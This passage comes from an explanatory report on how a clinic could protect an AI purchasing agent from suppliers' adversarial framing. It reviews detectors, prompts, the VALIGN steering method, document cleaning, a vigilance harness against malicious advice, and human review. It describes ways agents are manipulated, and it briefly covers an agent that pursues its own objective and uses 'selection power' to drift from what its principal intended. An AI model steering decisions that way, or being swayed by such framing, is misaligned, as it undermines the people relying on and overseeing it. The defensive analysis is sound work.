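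In the main experiment, agents read the 45 documents in batches and reacted to them as they would to a social media feed. When the models instead received all 45 in one dossier, which is closer to what the clinic's purchasing agent would read, the evidence that the audit's five-document test predicted the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). On the three versions of OpenAI's Codex, the audit ranked the effects very well (correlation 0.951), although the effects were small.

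All of these results come from stated choices about remote work. To use the method for purchasing, the clinic would have to write its own opposing sets about suppliers and check that the short test predicts the long one. It would then know which decisions need more protection. The audit cannot show whether a particular brochure changed a particular order, and it counts reasonable responses to evidence as susceptibility.

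### How many alarms would be real?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that clinics using the same agent make 10,000 purchasing decisions and attackers target 1 per cent of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other decisions would produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. These figures are illustrative, and no study has shown a 90 per cent detection rate for adversarial framing.

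| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent. In general, if *a* is the share of decisions under attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

At the 18 per cent false-alarm rate suggested by the paraphrase baseline, there would be 1,782 false alarms in this example, and fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. The rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for half of the alarms to be real.

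The share of decisions under attack matters just as much. The two estimates of hidden text in résumés were 1 per cent at Greenhouse and about 10 per cent at ManpowerGroup. If 10 per cent of decisions were under attack, the original detector would raise 1,350 alarms, of which 900 would be real. Nobody has a comparable estimate for adversarial framing, because it leaves no hidden text to count.

Combining two detectors could help. If each had the rates in the table and their errors were independent, requiring both to raise an alarm would catch 81 attacks and produce about 25 false alarms. In practice, their errors would probably overlap, because a close decision could set off both a mirrored-frame check and an attribution test.

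Reviewing 585 decisions may still be worthwhile if a wrong order is expensive, since people don't have to check the other 9,415. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in most cases may start approving them without much thought. The reviewer also needs to see the original documents beside a neutral version, not just the agent's summary.

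## What makes a decision harder to steer when nothing is detected?

If a brochure gets past every detector, the clinic can still try to make it harder for the brochure to change the agent's decision. It could tell the agent to be objective, warn it about biased sources or give it more time to reason. These precautions take little effort, but the evidence that they work is mostly poor.

### Instructions to be objective

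*Framing Matters* tried several simple interventions on the three small 2024 models from its main test. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B changed its stated decision, averaged over the three kinds of framing.

| Intervention | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Telling the model to evaluate objectively | 53.1% |
| Asking for its reasoning before the decision | 58.3% |
| Shifting to a third-person perspective | 52.8% |
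| Adding random noise to the hidden state | 36.0% |

The instruction to be objective also raised the flip rate from 28.6 to 50.7 per cent on Llama and from 21.9 to 52.3 per cent on Mistral. Two further methods, CAA and K-CAST, add a steering vector to the hidden state. Without them, 65.4 per cent of Mistral's decisions stayed the same with little change in the answer probabilities, compared with 48.0 per cent with CAA and 42.2 per cent with K-CAST.

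These interventions didn't help, but the flip rates cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that they amplify framing sensitivity. With the objectivity instruction, Qwen flipped 52.7 per cent of decisions under value-tinted narration, 52.9 per cent under temporal wording and 53.5 per cent under vivid wording. Without it, the rates were 47.2, 37.9 and 14.0 per cent. If the instruction had made framing more powerful, value-tinted narration and temporal wording should still have flipped more decisions than vivid wording. Instead, all three rates with the instruction are close to the 50 per cent expected if a model answered at random both times. The instruction may have changed the model's answers whatever the framing, and the paper reports in an appendix that such prompts shift the answers to the original cases.

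The exceptions were random noise, which reduced flips under temporal wording on Llama and Qwen, and a different prompt that told the model to decide from its values, which helped two of the three models. In the system prompt, this instruction cut the overall flip rate from 28.6 to 20.8 per cent on Llama and from 32.3 to 22.0 per cent on Qwen, but only from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent on Mistral. Putting it before or after the case helped Qwen less and slightly increased flips on Llama and Mistral. The clinic writes its agent's system prompt, so it could put the instruction there.

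### Warnings about one-sided evidence

Usman tested a warning on the seven open models that read 45 one-sided documents about remote work. He told them that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint, and asked them to assess each claim on its merits. The gap between decisions after pro-office and pro-remote documents shrank by only 0.025 of a step on average, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.281). OLMo 3's gap shrank by 0.175, which accounts for the whole average because the small changes in the other six models cancel out.

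The wording of the warning may be part of the problem. Each argument in a one-sided dossier can be reasonable, so assessing claims one by one will not reveal the missing arguments. The models also had no way to look for them. If the clinic warns its agent that supplier A chose which inspection reports to send, it should also let the agent request the rest.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning might help a model treat two equivalent descriptions the same way. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this idea on cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. It compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four model families, allowing up to 8,192 tokens of thinking. The reasoning model was no less biased in any family, and no model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more.

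Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain-loss framing, the kind used in the disease problem. In the "should not" audit, Grok 4.1 was also less sensitive with reasoning on than off.

These results may differ because reasoning can expose the framing in the disease problem with simple arithmetic, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die. The clinic's choice between patients and working conditions has no such check, so longer reasoning may only give its agent more time to elaborate on supplier A's emphasis.

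More information does not reliably remove framing effects either. *Information Access* let six models without extended reasoning open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The framing gap shrank in most models, but it fell within the study's threshold of 10 percentage points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Framing still clearly swayed choices in ten, and the other six were inconclusive. Both studies measured stated choices, and neither involved an attacker.

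### Steadying the model from inside

*Framing Matters* proposes VALIGN, a method that combines a prompt with two changes to the model's hidden state. The prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide its judgment.

For the first change, the researchers ask the model which criteria or values it bases its decisions on, and record its hidden state about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They remove variation due to style and scale the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction ŵ. When the model later decides a case, VALIGN pushes the hidden state *h* in that direction:

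h* = h + αŵ,

where α sets the strength of the push.

The second change removes directions associated with framing. The researchers subtract the hidden state for an original text from the hidden state for its temporal or vivid version. They repeat this for many texts and find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that account for the most variation in the differences. VALIGN then deletes the part of h* that lies along them:

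h′ = h* − Σ (h*·vᵢ)vᵢ.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers and urgent wording affected only the second. A plain description might produce (3, 2) and an urgent one (3, 5). The deletion sets the second number to zero, so both become (3, 0) and the urgent wording can no longer affect the decision.

The table shows flip rates without and with VALIGN.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
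|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 31.5% | 47.2% → 32.5% |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% → 13.3% | 23.0% → 16.8% | 37.9% → 19.5% |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% → 13.4% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 14.0% → 11.3% |

Every rate fell, but by very different amounts. Value-tinted narration matters most for the clinic because it is the closest to supplier A's brochure. VALIGN removed about two-thirds of the flips it caused on Llama, but with VALIGN, Mistral still flipped ten points more often under this narration than under neutral paraphrase. On Qwen, the simple system-prompt instruction achieved nearly the same overall rate as the full method (22.0 per cent compared with 21.1). The instruction is therefore useful for a clinic whose commercial provider does not give it access to the hidden state.

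Removing one part of VALIGN at a time shows that its protection depends on the type of framing. Without the deletion step, Llama's flip rate barely changed under value-tinted narration but rose to 45.6 per cent under temporal wording, compared with 30.2 per cent with no intervention. Pushing a model towards its values can therefore make it more sensitive to wording about time. The researchers built the deletion step from the same kinds of framing that they tested, and they didn't test it against an attacker looking for wording that gets around it.

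VALIGN also reduced the flip rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 86.1 to 38.2 per cent. Since the first figure is implausibly high, the size of this reduction is weak evidence about larger models.

### The cost of ignoring presentation

Consistency is useful only if the agent still responds to relevant information, such as prices and inspection reports. An agent that always ordered from the first supplier on its list would have a flip rate of zero, but it would ignore both.

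VALIGN risks making some models less accurate. Each role-conflict case has an expected answer based on how strong each obligation is. With VALIGN, Mistral's accuracy under value-tinted narration dropped by 18.8 percentage points to 42.1 per cent. Llama lost between 4.9 and 14.3 points, depending on the framing, while Qwen gained between 1.2 and 16.5. The researchers suggest that the values VALIGN reinforces may conflict with the obligation that should take priority.

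Accuracy on medical triage rose in every test, by 0.2 to 8.2 points. This is mildly reassuring, because VALIGN could have deleted information about how soon a patient needs treatment. But final accuracy was only 46 to 54 per cent, about what a model would get by guessing between two options.

Similarly, the clinic's agent should act on urgency when it is a fact about the offer, as when supplier B writes that it will stop deliveries next week. VALIGN also anchors the agent to the model's stated values, which the clinic may not share, so a steadier agent could make the same wrong tradeoff every time.

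### Cleaning the documents and stating the criteria

The FramingBench study, *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, recommends changing what the agent receives. Defences designed for prompt injection and other adversarial attacks were largely ineffective against the editorial techniques it tested. Cleaning the documents before the agent read them and having the user state the evaluation criteria both worked better. These results concern product rankings, and the abstract does not give the size of either improvement.

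The clinic could have a second model, with no power to place orders, convert both suppliers' brochures into a standard form. The form might include the unit price, the delivery time, how many inspections the factories had, how many they passed and who carried them out. Supplier A's line about forty more patients would become a price, and the clinic would apply the same calculation to both suppliers. The purchasing agent would see only the completed forms.

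A form also makes some omissions visible. If supplier A mentions two successful inspections but not the total, the field for the total stays blank, and the agent can ask supplier A or the inspectorate for the number. The agent should not guess, since Song and colleagues found that agents sometimes assume a preferred shop is cheap when its page gives no price.

Cleaning can remove useful information along with the attacks. *PARSE* (2026), which deals with agents in professional fields, points out that paraphrasing also rewrites legitimate language about authority. "Certified by the national inspectorate" might become "the supplier reports good standards", which omits the most useful detail, the certification. The cleaning model can also slant the text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, model-written text changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42 per cent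 of cases, averaged across the models tested. Asking for numbers, dates and named certificates leaves less room for slant than asking for a neutral summary.

Fixing the criteria in advance protects against a different part of the attack. The clinic could set both weights at 0.5 before it reads any offers and have ordinary software calculate the totals. With the earlier scores (supplier A is 4 points better for patients and 5 worse on labour), supplier A's total is 0.5 points lower than supplier B's, so the order goes to supplier B.

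An attacker who can no longer change the clinic's fixed weights by talking about patients can still change the scores by supplying hand-picked inspection reports. The clinic therefore also needs reliable facts.

Decision criteria may also help when a model makes the final choice itself. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) studied planted text that affects which brands a model recommends. Prompt-level defences helped only partly, and the paper attributes the improvement to the decision criteria they gave the model rather than to any defence against injection. This fits the earlier finding that shopping agents treat a tight budget almost as a hard rule.

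The criteria must be specific enough to settle the choice. Supplier A has much less room to argue about what "reject any supplier that passed fewer than 80 per cent of its inspections" means than about "good value and responsible production". But fixed rules encourage suppliers to do just enough to satisfy them, and they can miss important considerations that nobody foresaw. The clinic could let its agent report such considerations but not change the weights.

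### Teaching an agent when to trust advice

Robinson and colleagues tried to make agents more vigilant without making them ignore good advice. They tested two additions on the same browsing, shopping and code tasks, without retraining the six models.

The simpler addition was an awareness prompt. It told the agent that advice could be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow a recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct.

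The other was a *vigilance harness*, which splits the decision into three queries that cannot see one another's contexts. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without reading the adviser's arguments. A third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The harness uses the rating, *v*, to update λ, its estimate of the adviser's usefulness. With the published settings, λ starts at 0.5, and after the first piece of advice it becomes

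λ = 0.5 + 0.25·v·|v|.

If the adviser and the unaided model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

The table shows the change in success rate compared with having no advice. The last two rows combine the published changes.

| Protection | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
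| Awareness prompt | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

The harness recovered most of the performance lost to malicious advice. The awareness prompt recovered less than half and had almost no effect on the code tasks. But both protections removed most of the benefit of good advice. Robinson and colleagues describe the harness as retaining that benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of only 2.7 points. They attribute the loss to the models' high success rates, which give the harness little basis for following advice.

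If τ is 0.7, a typical success rate in these tests, λ exceeds it after one piece of advice only if *v* is above about 0.89, but good suggestions received an average rating of 0.54. The shopping and code tasks each involve a single decision, so an adviser cannot build up trust unless the harness carries λ over from earlier tasks.

In these tests, the harness performed much like ignoring the adviser altogether. If all failures are equally bad, the harness does better than trusting all advice when more than about 32 per cent of the advice is malicious, and better than ignoring all advice when less than about 39 per cent is. These limits are rough because there were only 24 tasks, but the harness seems to be the best policy only within a narrow range.

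The clinic could use the same separation, for example by having the agent rate each supplier from the completed forms before it reads any sales arguments. To rate an option, though, a model needs a clear goal, such as fixing a security hole when it judges a code change. The clinic would therefore have to say how much each value counts before the agent could rate an order with supplier A.

### Why restricting actions is not enough

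Security engineers often isolate an agent's capabilities, so that it can use only the tools and data a task requires. Isolation stopped the reworded injections in Rahman and Kim's tests. The clinic could likewise prevent its agent from emailing patient records, buying from unapproved firms or spending more than a set amount.

However, suppliers A and B are both approved, and both orders are within budget. Tighter restrictions do not help unless the clinic removes one of the suppliers, which would mean making the choice itself.

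de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, give a name to the authority that remains. *Selection power* is the ability to influence an outcome by deciding which options someone considers, which ones they see and how those options look. If *Y* is the set of permitted options, the agent presents some subset *S* of it, along with reasons. Every option in *S* can comply with the rules while the outcomes still drift away from what the principal intended. The two researchers, who work at the bank Santander, call this *cosmetic alignment*.

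One proposed design limits an agent's authority to select an option separately from its authority to act, while leaving its reasoning free. A system outside the agent generates the candidate options, and other components narrow them down and check the stated reasons. "No action" is a valid outcome, so the agent does not have to choose something. The designers tested this in simulated financial decisions under several kinds of attack, including skewed framing. They report that it prevented an agent from guaranteeing a particular outcome, although some options still came up more often than others.

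Their adversary is the agent itself, which pursues its own objective, and they exclude manipulation of the human principal. Supplier A is an outsider, but if it can steer the agent, it gains whatever selection power the agent has, so limiting that power should help against both adversaries.

### Limits on the agent's authority

The clinic could first limit steering by using fixed criteria, so that the agent doesn't weigh the values itself. The clinic can also control how the agent collects evidence. Usman recommends diverse retrieval and independent routes to evidence rather than warnings. For example, the clinic could require the agent to get both suppliers' inspection records from the inspectorate before it compares the suppliers.

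Giving each side equal space can be unfair. If supplier A failed eight inspections out of ten, a dossier with two passes and two failures looks balanced but makes its record seem much better than it is. The agent needs the full record or a random sample. Balance makes more sense for arguments about values, where no complete record exists. Even then, a balanced dossier moved the open models away from the choices they made with nothing to read.

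The third limit is to send some decisions to a person. Close decisions are well suited to this, because a small change in an estimate is more likely to flip them. Suppose the clinic keeps its equal weights and has a person review any order where the total is between −1 and +1. With a true labour deficit of 5 points, the total is −0.5, so a person would review the order. To win the order without review, Supplier A would have to get the agent to estimate the deficit at less than 2 points. If the clinic had no review rule, an estimate just below 4 would be enough.

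The band has to use a calculated margin or repeated runs, not the agent's stated confidence. It can still fail, because a persuasive document may make a close decision look clear, so the clinic should also review a random sample of orders outside the band.

Irreversible decisions deserve review even when the margin is wide. A three-year contract can do much more damage than an order the clinic can cancel the next day. The clinic might let its agent place small trial orders alone and require a signature for any longer commitment. A trial order also produces evidence about delivery and quality that supplier A did not select.

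### What the reviewer reads

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias*, participants were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. Nobody was trying to steer them. A supplier that wrote its brochure to influence a model's summary of it might have a larger effect.

The clinic can reduce this risk by having the reviewer make a choice from the criteria and the two completed forms before reading the agent's recommendation. If the reviewer and the agent chose differently, the reviewer would go back to the original documents and the inspectorate's records. The reviewer could still be misled, since the forms may contain errors and people are susceptible to framing too. But supplier A would have to influence two separate judgments, and the reviewer would know which claims came from supplier A.

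Reading original documents also takes time, which the clinic hoped to save by using an agent. If too many orders reach the reviewer, the clinic will be tempted to go back to approving summaries. Clear criteria also help here by settling many choices that would otherwise need a person.
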